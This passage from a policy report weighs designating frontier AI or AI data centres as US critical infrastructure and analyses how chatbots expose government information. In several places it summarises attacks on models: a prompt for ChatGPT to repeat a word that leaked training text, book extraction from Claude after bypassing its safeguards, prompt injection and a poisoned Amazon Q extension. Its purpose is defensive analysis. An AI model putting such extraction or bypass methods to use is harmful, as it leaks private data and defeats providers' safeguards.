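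Sources disagree on whether designation brings obligations. According to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), each lead agency has authority to set minimum security requirements. The Congressional Research Service instead describes voluntary partnerships that often depend on private owners' willingness to take part. The Service's description better fits designation by itself, since an agency's power to give orders normally comes from another law. For example, a separate statute lets the Secretary of Energy order grid operators to take emergency measures during a declared grid emergency.

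*The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 report from Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the fullest case for an AI sector. It asks Congress for separate powers to set security baselines, and so effectively concedes that designation alone would not provide them. The report does expect designation to bring one duty, which is to report cyber incidents under a 2022 law. But the government's proposed rule under that law would cover companies above a certain size in any existing sector, and each company would identify the sector closest to its business. A large AI developer might well count as an information technology company and have to report even without designation, once the rule is final. In February 2026 the government was still seeking comments on the draft.

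The help has also become less dependable. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the arrangements that had let companies and agencies coordinate, sometimes confidentially, since 2006. CyberScoop reported in February 2026 that Nick Andersen of CISA had discussed plans for a replacement and for an AI information-sharing centre. Companies also rely on a 2015 law that protects them when they monitor and share information about digital threats. As of mid-November, that law was due to expire in December, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

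By early December 2026 the US government had probably not designated AI as a critical infrastructure sector. Blaze Media's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026) quotes an administration statement of 2 December about bringing together AI developers, cloud providers and chip companies with "our critical infrastructure providers". The statement lists the AI companies separately from those providers. It came a week after The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), and its wording would have been odd if the administration had just created an AI sector.

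### The argument for an AI sector

In 2021 CISA proposed a four-part test for new sectors. A candidate should be a coherent group of assets with common functions, its disruption should be debilitating, existing rules should fail to manage its risks, and it should stand to gain from coordination. Americans for Responsible Innovation applies this test to a very broad sector that runs from chip design and manufacturing through data centres and model developers to the platforms that deliver AI to customers. Its argument goes roughly like this:

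1. Essential services have woven AI into their work.
2. Most of them rely on models from a handful of companies.
3. A failure or compromise at one of those companies can therefore spread across many services at once.
4. No existing agency or set of rules manages that risk.
5. So the president should designate AI as a sector, with its own lead agency.

There is plenty of evidence for the first step, but most of it concerns use. In a 2024 survey by the consultancy Ernst & Young, 64 per cent of federal employees and 51 per cent of state and local employees used AI applications daily or several times a week. The Food and Drug Administration uses AI in reviewing drug applications, and banks have used it to detect fraud for more than a decade. Much of this is older machine learning, though, which an outage at a frontier developer would not normally affect. A footnote in the same report cites a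 2025 study in which 60 per cent of surveyed organisations had evaluated enterprise-grade generative AI tools but only 5 per cent had put one into production.

Figures from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, come closer to showing dependence. It counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI in the public sector, meaning that the output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects on citizens or national security. It also reports that over half of federal agencies are adopting AI agents. But a count of important uses doesn't show what staff would do if the system were unavailable.

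Military use is probably the best candidate for real dependence on frontier AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that US forces used AI tools on classified data for real-time targeting in operations in Iran, where losing a tool for even an hour might matter a good deal. But military systems that handle classified data normally run on separate computers, so an outage of the public service might not affect them. If they are national security systems, they also already have their own security regime.

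### How long users can wait

Dependence on frontier AI becomes critical only when an outage would do serious harm. This happens when the user's work cannot wait for the provider to repair the service or for the user to switch to a substitute, such as another model, an older program or a clerk with a telephone.

If a ministry uses an assistant to sort letters from the public, a four-hour outage does almost no harm because the letters can wait a week. An outage affects a hospital that uses a model to draft discharge notes more, but doctors can type the notes themselves for a day or two. The difficult case is a service that has cut the staff who did the work by hand. It may have had a workable substitute when it bought the model but no longer have one three years later.

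Past outages have lasted hours. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers were unavailable or badly degraded for a little over four hours. OpenAI traced the failure to a new monitoring service that overloaded the software controlling its server clusters. Many people lost an afternoon's work, but the effect on the country was nowhere near debilitating. That counts against calling frontier models critical because of outages lasting hours, at least at 2024 levels of use, but it is weak evidence about a two-week outage or one that happens after agents have taken over more of the work.

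Switching should help, because several companies sell capable models. Suppose a bank can use either of two models and each is unavailable for 0.5 per cent of the year, or about 44 hours. If their failures are independent, both will be down together for

0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.22 hours

which is about 13 minutes a year. The calculation is only as good as the assumption of independence. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the web, disrupted access to both ChatGPT and Claude over about three hours. A bank that had carefully bought both could have lost both, because the two services shared a supplier that probably didn't appear in the bank's register.

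Switching also takes preparation. An employee can open a different general-purpose chatbot in a minute, but an agent that reads case files and fills in forms depends on prompts, permissions and tests that the bank has built around one model's behavior. If the bank has never run the agent on the second model, it would probably need days or weeks of testing before trusting the agent with payments. During a widespread outage, the second provider might also have no spare capacity because everybody else is switching too. The American Security Project notes that demand for AI computing already outpaces supply.

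The Congressional Research Service recounts how Allied strategists in the Second World War looked for the few industrial sites whose destruction would cripple the Axis war economy. They struggled to identify these sites, and successful raids often achieved less than expected because the wider system adapted. This history is one reason to doubt predictions of collapse based only on how important a system looks. It also helps explain a later shift in US policy from guarding assets towards keeping functions going. CISA now lists 55 "national critical functions", and the functional approach is meant to make any single component less critical. For frontier AI, that would mean paying as much attention to the backup plans of users such as hospitals as to the developer's servers.

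### How failures spread

Americans for Responsible Innovation uses the NIST term "algorithmic monoculture" for a situation in which many important decisions depend on the same model. Organisations that all use one model may make the same mistake on the same day, just as farmers who all plant one variety of potato can lose the whole crop to one disease. Switching models helps less against this danger than against an outage, because users may not notice that anything is wrong.

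The report's best example is a July 2025 incident involving Amazon Q Developer, a tool that helps programmers write code. An attacker slipped malicious instructions into an official version of the tool's extension, which had 964,000 installations and which Amazon distributed through a widely used marketplace. The instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error. One intrusion can therefore put a very large number of users at risk. However, the attacker compromised the software around the model, not the model itself, and attacks on popular software have spread this way for years. The incident supports the claim about concentration better than it supports the claim that AI is unlike anything else.

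Some of the strongest evidence of cascading failure concerns data centres' effect on the electricity grid rather than people's use of AI. A large data centre draws so much power that changes in its demand affect the grid. The American Security Project warns that attackers who manipulate a centre's workload could make its demand swing suddenly by more than 100 megawatts. Since late 2025, data centres have also disconnected unexpectedly from the eastern and Texan grids, prompting operators to change how they model and monitor such large loads. If enough centres disconnect together, the grid can become unstable, and homes and hospitals may lose power even if they do not use AI.

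Failures in other infrastructure can also disrupt AI services. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, while a large transformer can take months or years to replace. The utilities that supply them are sometimes vulnerable to attack. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, spent ten months inside a small Massachusetts utility that handles both electricity and drinking water. Americans for Responsible Innovation also says that losing 0.1 per cent of data packets can stall a training run, but this matters less here because a stalled run delays the next model and need not interrupt the service that customers are using.

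### Designating only the data centres

The American Security Project proposes a narrower designation, under which AI data centres would become the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. CISA would oversee the sector with more money and staff, and the federal government would set baselines for physical and digital security. A data centre fits the legal test more easily than "the AI sector" does because it has a fixed location, officials can estimate how much depends on it, and an attacker can disable it.

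On 1 March 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards used drones to strike three Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. Iranian state media said one reason for the strikes was that the sites might have hosted American military and intelligence work. Johnson adds that Ukrainian drone strikes on the Russian online retailer Wildberries disrupted internet services. Attacks within the United States have been much smaller, with protesters throwing homemade explosives at generators and other exposed equipment.

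These attacks show that states now regard data centres as targets. They are weaker evidence for an AI designation, because Amazon's sites run ordinary cloud services for all kinds of customers. The sites were also outside the United States, and a US designation mainly organises help and coordination at home. The American Security Project itself says that no legal framework defines what the government owes to privately owned, American-linked AI facilities in other countries.

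The project's cost estimates also suggest that defences are a small part of the answer. By 2030, the project calls for at least $500 billion of investment in computing beyond current projections, and $2 billion for cyber and physical defences. Most of the money would go on capacity, some of which could take over when another site fails. This would help with bombs, floods and power cuts, but would do little about a faulty model update, since a developer that sends the same update to every site can break all of them at once. A broad AI sector would cover the developer's updates as well as the buildings, which is its main advantage over the narrower proposal and the source of most objections to it.

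### Does AI need its own sector?

Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told Johnson that he expects at least frontier models to count as critical infrastructure one day. He left open whether they would fall under a new sector or an existing one such as information technology. CISA already leads the information technology sector. If it also led an AI sector, as Americans for Responsible Innovation wants, the formal change might only move the same companies from one CISA-led sector to another.

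The group can reply that the separate list would matter. It wants the government to include AI in the national risk management plan that goes to the president every two years, share intelligence estimates about AI with companies, and identify "systemically important" AI firms. An agency responsible for information technology in general may never do these things. But the directive already tells CISA to identify systemically important entities, meaning organisations whose disruption could have nationally significant, cascading effects. If AI developers belong to the information technology sector, CISA could apparently identify three or four of them as systemically important without waiting for a new list.

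Space companies and cloud providers have made similar claims, and the rejection of the space proposal is an awkward precedent for AI. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank, recommended a space sector in 2023. The White House declined in 2024 because, officials explained, space was already so ingrained in many sectors that a separate one made no sense. They also turned down the bioeconomy, because its risks were not distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that space already had regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission, while AI has no regime equal to its risks. This distinction is reasonable, but the officials' stated reason could apply to AI too, since advocates of an AI sector begin by arguing that AI is ingrained everywhere. The more successfully they show that AI runs through banking, energy and health, the easier it is to reply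 that the lead agencies for those sectors should deal with it.

The Treasury can ask a bank what it would do without its AI model, and it knows far more about banks than an AI agency would. But it is badly placed to examine a developer's update process, which affects hospitals and power companies just as much. The best reason for some central body is therefore that a failure at one developer can affect many sectors at once, while users' dependence on AI is mostly a matter for the existing sectors.

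### Who would lead

Hayden also predicted a turf war. Commerce and Treasury have played prominent roles in the administration's AI policy, and HSToday's *Gold Eagle Initiative Aims to Accelerate Cyber Vulnerability Response Across Critical Infrastructure* describes a programme for fixing software flaws that the White House, the Treasury, CISA's parent department and the Department of War lead jointly. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, told Johnson that CISA made the most sense as the lead because of its statutory mission, its experience with eight sectors and its ability to coordinate across government. Her report nonetheless asks CISA to write data-centre guidance with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of Commerce, so sharing the lead to some extent seems unavoidable.

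CISA's capacity is a more immediate problem. In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that the president's budget for the following year proposed cutting up to 766 more full-time posts, although the agency was by then planning to hire again. Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026) reported that CISA was making nearly 200 job offers in June, while Andersen called for "ruthless prioritization". A short-staffed lead agency can hold meetings and circulate warnings, but it will struggle to inspect data centres or examine how developers release their models.

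Andersen also seems to want fewer broad categories. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that CISA is beginning to move away from classifying infrastructure by sector and towards focusing on "crown jewels", the specific systems adversaries are most likely to attack. A short list of data centres and developers would suit that policy, but a sector ranging from chip factories to chatbots would not.

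Past experience gives good reason to be cautious about long lists. According to the Congressional Research Service, the national database of important assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, by which time it included petting zoos and water parks. Auburn (2025) argues that three decades of broadening the term "critical infrastructure" have made it harder to set priorities. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, goes further and calls the framework "simply unfit" for regulating AI, because nearly anything can qualify. These objections apply most strongly to listing the whole AI sector, and much less to a list of, say, twenty sites and four companies, provided officials can keep it that short.

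Compliance could also draw effort away from resilience. A developer might satisfy every rule on fences, passwords and staff vetting and still take all its customers offline with a bad update, much as OpenAI did in December 2024. Advocates can answer that baseline rules address other dangers. The American Security Project points out that no general federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres, which is a strange omission if those centres support vital services. The rules should probably include practical tests. A hospital that has to work without its model for one day a year will quickly find out whether it has a fallback, which an audit of documents may never reveal.

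### Harm while the service keeps running

The infrastructure view does not cover the theft of model weights, and better evidence about outages would not change that. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's weights, the theft might be a disaster for national security and still cause neither "incapacity" nor "destruction", because copying does not interrupt the developer's service.

A stolen model does not become critical infrastructure because the thief could use it to attack the power grid. Such an attack would certainly be debilitating, but the grid would meet the legal test, and the model would be the weapon used against it.

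This weakens part of the case for an AI sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI's risks are distinctive, citing poisoned training data, stolen weights, distillation (training a rival model on the original's outputs) and the concentration of models. Weight theft and distillation may well make AI unusual, but both leave the service running, so they don't show that disrupting it would be debilitating. The group could fairly answer that once outages have justified a designation, the lead agency can also help protect against theft, for instance by sharing intelligence about spies.

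The exact wording matters here, and other definitions are broader. CISA's list of national critical functions covers "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction", which would include a model that keeps running after someone has secretly altered it. In Britain, the official definition of critical national infrastructure refers to "loss or compromise", with consequences that include a significant impact on national security. On a natural reading, these tests treat the same three events differently:

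| Test | The model stops | Someone secretly alters the model | Someone copies the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US statute | Covered if the effect is debilitating | Arguable | Not covered |
| CISA's critical functions | Covered if the effect is debilitating | Covered if the effect is debilitating | Not covered |
| British definition | Covered if the impact is serious enough | Covered if the impact is serious enough | Arguably covered |

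Britain has not used this breadth to designate frontier models, but in September 2024 it designated data centres, much as the American Security Project now proposes for the United States. The decision brought a dedicated team of officials, priority access to the security agencies and better coordination in emergencies. As under US law, designation did not by itself impose new security duties. The government proposed those separately in a November 2025 bill that would regulate larger data centres and require them to report serious incidents.

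The European Union's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, imposes binding security duties on listed types of business, including data-centre and cloud providers. It generally applies to medium-sized and large companies, whether or not a particular company has been shown to be vital to the nation. A covered company must manage its security risks, send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. For companies in the stricter class, national law must allow fines of at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

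NIS2 has no category for AI developers. A developer that sells access to a hosted model may count as a cloud provider, but the directive defines cloud services in terms of shared computing resources, and it is debatable whether a hosted model fits that definition. For a company that is covered, the copying of model weights or the theft of customer conversations could be a reportable incident, because the directive's definition includes compromised confidentiality as well as lost service. An official who pastes a confidential paper into a chatbot that is working normally would probably not trigger a report, because no one has broken into the system.

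## Frontier AI as a channel for intelligence exposure

People who classify frontier AI as an intelligence risk typically worry about cases like an official pasting a confidential paper into a chatbot that is working normally. The harm depends mostly on what a foreign government could learn from the paper.

Intelligence exposure is the loss of control over information that a foreign intelligence service could use. It can happen without a data breach, which in the usual sense requires somebody to get at data without permission. In March 2023, a ChatGPT bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. This was a breach, though most of the titles probably had little intelligence value. In the summer of 2025, thousands of ChatGPT conversations were exposed without a breach. They appeared in Google's search results because their owners had shared them by link and ticked a box that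 made them discoverable. The software worked as designed, but OpenAI removed the feature because some users had apparently not understood what the box did.

Under this definition, information is exposed once its owner loses control of it, even if no spy has read it. A ministry can seldom find out whether a foreign intelligence service has seen a document, so it has to act on the loss of control and judge how likely it is that the document will be read and how much harm that would do. This makes exposure easy to exaggerate, because nearly everything people type into an outside service leaves their control. An assessment should therefore start with whether a foreign intelligence service would want the information.

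### What users type

Suppose a ministry official pastes a document into a consumer chatbot. The browser encrypts the text before sending it, so someone tapping the line cannot read it. The provider's servers then decrypt it because the model needs readable text. Automatic filters may check it for misuse and pass a suspicious conversation to a human reviewer. The service saves the document and the model's answer so that the official can return to the conversation. The ministry's only control over that copy is through the provider's terms of service, which the official accepted.

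According to The Independent's *Trump’s head of cyber security uploaded ‘sensitive’ materials to a public ChatGPT*, unnamed officials told Politico that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. The documents were not classified, but they were marked "for official use only". Most staff at CISA's parent department could not access ChatGPT, but Gottumukkala had obtained an exception. The uploads set off automatic alerts, and senior officials reviewed whether any harm had been done but did not publish a conclusion.

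CISA's director of public affairs replied that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT with departmental controls in place, and that his use was "short-term and limited". She said he last used it in mid-July 2025, but Lacsina reports in *Indian-origin US cyber agency chief uploaded sensitive files to ChatGPT* that CISA's sensors flagged several uploads in August.

The harm was probably modest. Contracting documents can show a foreign service which products an agency is buying, and so where to look for weaknesses, but they are rarely very valuable. Text entered into ChatGPT could reach its nearly one billion users, as The Independent suggests, only if OpenAI trained a model on the text, the model memorised it, and someone extracted it. It is more certain that OpenAI held a copy that the agency could not delete by itself. CISA's controls partly succeeded, because they alerted officials,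 but only after the documents had left the agency.

### What the provider stores

Deleting a conversation does not always end the exposure, though users often assume it does. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company over its use of their articles and wanted the logs as evidence. OpenAI had normally erased a conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it, but the order required it to keep such conversations until the obligation to preserve new logs ended on 26 September.

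The order covered consumer accounts and many business users. According to OpenAI, it did not affect the Enterprise and education versions of ChatGPT, or developers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which the company does not store the text. In November 2025, Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

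This was ordinary litigation, which OpenAI fought, and did not involve espionage. But an official who deleted a conversation in June 2025 would have been wrong to expect it to be gone by July. A court can suspend a provider's promise to delete data after 30 days, but the provider cannot hand over past conversations it never kept. Removing names protects a ministry less than it protects a private person, because the subject matter alone may reveal who owns a government document.

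Employees with access to stored conversations could also misuse them, and social media offers a precedent. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* recalls the case of Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee convicted in 2022 of spying for Saudi officials, who wanted to identify their anonymous critics. A chatbot provider may hold far more information about its users than their names.

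### What connected tools let the model read

Organisations increasingly connect models to mailboxes, calendars and file stores so that staff don't have to paste anything. When a user asks a question, the software searches the connected sources and copies passages that look relevant into the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. The user doesn't choose which passages are copied, so asking when the minister is free next week might send the provider half of the minister's diary.

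Assistants connected to an organisation's files also change what colleagues can find. Many organisations have folders that too many people can open, and this does little harm while few people know the folders exist. An assistant that applies every permission correctly can still bring up the contents of these folders in reply to an innocent question. This exposure doesn't need an attacker, though an outsider could also use prompt injection to extract the same material.

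Prosecutors describe something similar in the case of the OpenAI engineer the FBI arrested in October 2026. According to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, the criminal complaint alleges that he used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, their calendars and the places where executives and outside partners met. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, citing Fortune, adds that he allegedly asked an internal tool about OpenAI's meetings with a Saudi ministry and HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state AI company. If the allegations are true, the productivity tool may have helped him choose which room to bug.

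### What a model retains

If a provider trains a model on users' conversations, some of the text can end up in the model's weights. The same can happen when a ministry fine-tunes a model, or trains it further, on the ministry's own files. Researchers call this memorisation and test for it by trying to extract the text from the model.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, generated 600,000 passages with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on public web pages. They ranked the passages by signs of memorisation, such as an unusually high probability under the model, and selected 1,800 to check. About one in three of these (604) were copies of training data. Some contained the names, telephone numbers and addresses of private individuals.

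Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) then attacked ChatGPT itself in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They asked it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After a while the model sometimes stopped and produced other text. The researchers compared this text with a very large collection of web pages and counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched. With about $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages.

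Both models are long out of date, and OpenAI acted against the repeated-word trick. Newer models also memorise training text, though to very different degrees. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) extracted about 96 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, but only about 4 per cent from GPT-4.1.

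Models memorise repeated text much more readily than text that appears once. Bestselling novels are copied and quoted all over the web, so a model's ability to reproduce one is a poor guide to whether it would reproduce a government document. If an official pastes a brief into a consumer service once, a model is unlikely to reproduce it word for word, even if the provider trains on it. Fine-tuning is more concerning because the model may train on a small set of sensitive files several times.

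A ministry can measure that risk before it lets anyone use the fine-tuned model. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini, Liu and colleagues proposed planting an invented secret, called a canary, in the training data. After training, the tester uses the model to rank every possible version of the secret by likelihood and calculates

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true one)

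Suppose the canary is a tariff figure with 1,024 possible values. If the model has learned nothing about it, the true figure will typically fall near the middle of the model's ranking of those values, which gives an exposure of about 1. If the model ranks the true figure fourth, the exposure is 10 − 2 = 8. An attacker who worked down the ranking would reach it in four guesses instead of about 500. The attacker would still need a way to recognise the right answer, so a high score is a warning about the training method and does not prove that a real secret has leaked.

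### What patterns of use reveal

An observer can sometimes infer the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation without decrypting it. Many chatbots send their answers in small encrypted pieces as the model produces them, and the size and timing of the pieces depend on the text. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained software to distinguish questions about the legality of money laundering from questions on other subjects, using only size and timing, and tested it on 28 models. They estimated that, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic, the software could still identify 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations for many models without a false alarm. Several providers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, have since added measures to disguise the sizes of the pieces.

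The provider can see directly which organisation is using the service, how many people are active, at what hours and in which languages. If a small fisheries department suddenly works past midnight for a week, mostly in Norwegian, someone with the usage records could make a fair guess at what it is preparing for.

A history of prompts reveals much more. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that investigators accuse the engineer of using his wife's chatbot account to research how to build a continuous audio recorder, trigger it by speech and encrypt its memory card. CBS News dates the prompts to 24–30 September, the week the device was planted. If the prosecutors are right, the chatbot's records contained the plan almost step by step.

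### Aggregation

In aggregation, items that are harmless separately become sensitive together. In November 2017 the fitness company Strava published a world map of its users' exercise routes. One soldier's run reveals little, but many runs around the same perimeter traced the outlines of military bases in otherwise empty desert. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, US officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that qualifies for classification and that the individual items do not reveal.

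Suppose three people in a trade ministry use the same chatbot in the same week. An assistant asks it to translate a Geneva hotel's cancellation terms, an economist asks how domestic steelmakers would cope with a lower tariff, and a lawyer asks for a tactful way to announce a five-year phase-out. A security officer could reasonably approve each request on its own, but someone who read all three would learn where the ministry is going and which concession it is preparing.

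A rough calculation shows how quickly weak clues add up. Suppose a foreign analyst starts with a 5 per cent estimate that the ministry will give up its steel tariff, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose each clue is four times as likely to appear if the ministry will concede as if it won't.

after one clue: 4 / (4 + 19) ≈ 17 per cent

after three clues: 4³ / (4³ + 19) ≈ 77 per cent

The calculation treats the clues as independent, but clues from colleagues preparing for the same talks are not, so the true gain would be smaller. Even so, the analyst's guess could go from unlikely to probably right although nobody typed a secret. Rules that rely on marking individual documents handle this badly, because none of the three prompts would need marking on its own.

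Shared research projects raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, examines AI companies' work with the laboratories that maintain US nuclear weapons. The classified weapons systems run on isolated networks, but AI training and scientific modelling often take place on less restricted ones. CSIS warns that an intruder looking for commercial AI secrets there could also find intelligence about "nuclear-adjacent capabilities". It recommends that the laboratories keep the most sensitive datasets in-house and that the government designate frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, mainly for the intelligence sharing and incident response this would bring.

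### The AI company as a target

A foreign intelligence service might also be interested in the AI company itself, which knows what its unreleased models can do and which governments it is talking to. The October 2026 arrest at OpenAI is the best-documented recent case of someone allegedly recording such conversations, though the public evidence doesn't show that a foreign state was behind the alleged recording.

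According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder around 30 September, plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed the recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, two days earlier and that its contents were encrypted. Meetings in the room often covered research, product plans and OpenAI's dealings with governments. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025.

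Alfozan is charged only with intercepting, or trying to intercept, private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, reports that the judge set the trial for 20 January 2027 and that prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with espionage.

Senior officials presented the case as a national security matter from the start, but the evidence is mixed. In October prosecutors said that Alfozan might have wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both. They cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who, according to The Straits Times, had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that in November prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen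 trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. The magistrate judge, Alex Tse, who had earlier refused bail, then granted release on a $1 million bond and remarked that there was no "spy story" at present.

At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found company trade secrets on his computer. An engineer could have such material for his job, so its presence doesn't prove theft. Alfozan's lawyer expects most, if not all, of the government's concerns to prove unfounded. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that they would argue for revocation on 3 December.

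OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that the arrested employee had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Even if that remains true and the recordings never reached another government, recordings of dozens of confidential meetings would have left the company's control if the allegations are correct. A risk register that listed only software and weights would not have covered that loss.

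Handling the evidence raises the same problem. Constantin reports that prosecutors are contesting the defence's plan to review evidence with Claude. Whatever their reasons, the evidence could include recordings of OpenAI's executives, and Claude is made by Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

The January conviction of former Google engineer Linwei Ding is much stronger evidence of insider risk. The jury found him guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI employee arrested over alleged planting of listening device* mentions an AI researcher who suggested that Chinese spies had infiltrated both OpenAI and Anthropic. He offered no evidence, so a threat model shouldn't treat his claim as an established fact.

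### Threats and controls

The resulting threat model has three kinds of actor. A foreign intelligence service may break into the provider, recruit one of its employees or watch its network traffic. An insider at the provider or the ministry may act for such a service, for money or out of curiosity. A court or government may compel the provider to keep or disclose data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a valid legal demand can require an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad, so a European ministry's choice of a domestic data centre does not put its data beyond American law. Foreign ownership of a provider can add further routes to the data.

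The cheapest control is a rule about which information may enter which system. It needs a usable alternative, because staff who can't open a chatbot on an office computer may well use their own phones. The Department of Homeland Security had its own chatbot, DHSChat, which Lacsina describes as configured to prevent data from leaving federal systems, but Gottumukkala still had an exception for the public tool. If senior people can negotiate exceptions, the rule is weakest for the documents likely to be of most interest.

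Short retention reduces what a later intruder, insider or court can obtain, and zero retention reduces it further. Neither helps against someone who reads the traffic as it arrives. Before switching on an assistant that connects to its data, the organisation should correct its file permissions, then connect only what the task needs. It can also record which passages the assistant retrieved, because a log of the final answers alone would omit documents that the assistant read but did not mention.

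In an isolated deployment, the government runs a copy of the model on computers it controls, which have no connection to the public internet and no way to send prompts back to the developer. CSIS reports that Los Alamos National Laboratory runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its own supercomputer, Venado. In 2024 Microsoft described an isolated version of GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies that could read files but did not learn from them, so it also could not memorise their contents.

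Isolation has drawbacks. The government may wait months for a newer model and has to use its own cleared staff for updates and repairs. The developer has to let its weights leave its own data centre, which creates another place to steal them from. Isolation also does little to prevent leaks by insiders. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a young airman with access to classified networks, posted secret documents in an online chat group. An assistant that could search and summarise everything on the network might have helped him find the most damaging documents much faster.

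Vetting is therefore necessary for isolated systems as well as for providers. Amy Kremer of Humans First, quoted by Mint, worries particularly about foreign nationals at AI companies. Nationality can matter because a government may be able to pressure someone through relatives at home, but it is a crude test. Abouammo, the convicted Twitter employee, was a US citizen. Alfozan had lived in the United States for 15 years and was applying for citizenship, and whether he did anything wrong is for a jury to decide. Checks on everyone who can read stored conversations, query the executives' calendars or enter a particular room would cover citizens and foreign nationals alike. The Korea Times notes that the OpenAI conference room had no security camera when someone installed the device.

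### A negotiating brief in three systems

Suppose a ministry's twelve-page brief for trade talks contains the opening offer, the lowest acceptable result, a ranked list of concessions and unflattering remarks about the other side's chief negotiator. An official wants to cut it to two pages by evening. How much the brief is exposed depends heavily on where she does this.

| Route | Consumer chatbot | Business account | Isolated government system |
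|---|---|---|---|
| What she types | The provider receives the whole brief | The provider receives it under a contract | The brief stays on government computers |
| What the provider stores | The brief, usually until she deletes it and for some time afterwards | Whatever the contract allows, possibly nothing | Nothing; the ministry keeps any logs |
| Connected tools | Normally none of the ministry's files | Any files the ministry has connected | Any files on the isolated network that the ministry has connected |
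| What the model retains | Possibly something, if her settings allow training | Normally nothing, because the contract rules out training | Nothing, unless the ministry fine-tunes the model |
| Patterns of use | One person's activity, perhaps under a private address | The whole ministry's activity, under its own name | Visible only to government staff |

The consumer chatbot is the worst place for the brief. The ministry probably doesn't know the copy exists, so it can't ask for it to be deleted or warn its negotiators. If it does find out, it should assume that the other side might know the least it would accept, and decide whether to change its position. That decision could have more serious consequences than any problem a cleaner or an IT department could fix.

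A business account improves most rows of the table, but the provider's computers still process the brief as readable text, and a foreign court or an employee with the right access might still obtain it. The provider can also see that the whole trade department has become busy, which it might not have noticed from one official's private account. If the assistant draws on connected files that contain the legal department's doubts about the draft treaty, the two-page summary may be more sensitive than the brief was.

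The isolated system is the right choice if the talks matter enough for a foreign intelligence service to make an effort to spy on them. For a routine agreement on fruit labels, a business account with zero retention is probably sufficient, and if the ministry insists on isolation, the official might go back to using her phone. Even with the isolated system, the ministry has to decide who else can search for the brief, because the other government may find it easier to recruit one of forty officials who can open it than to attack a well-defended provider.

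### Compared with email, search and cloud storage

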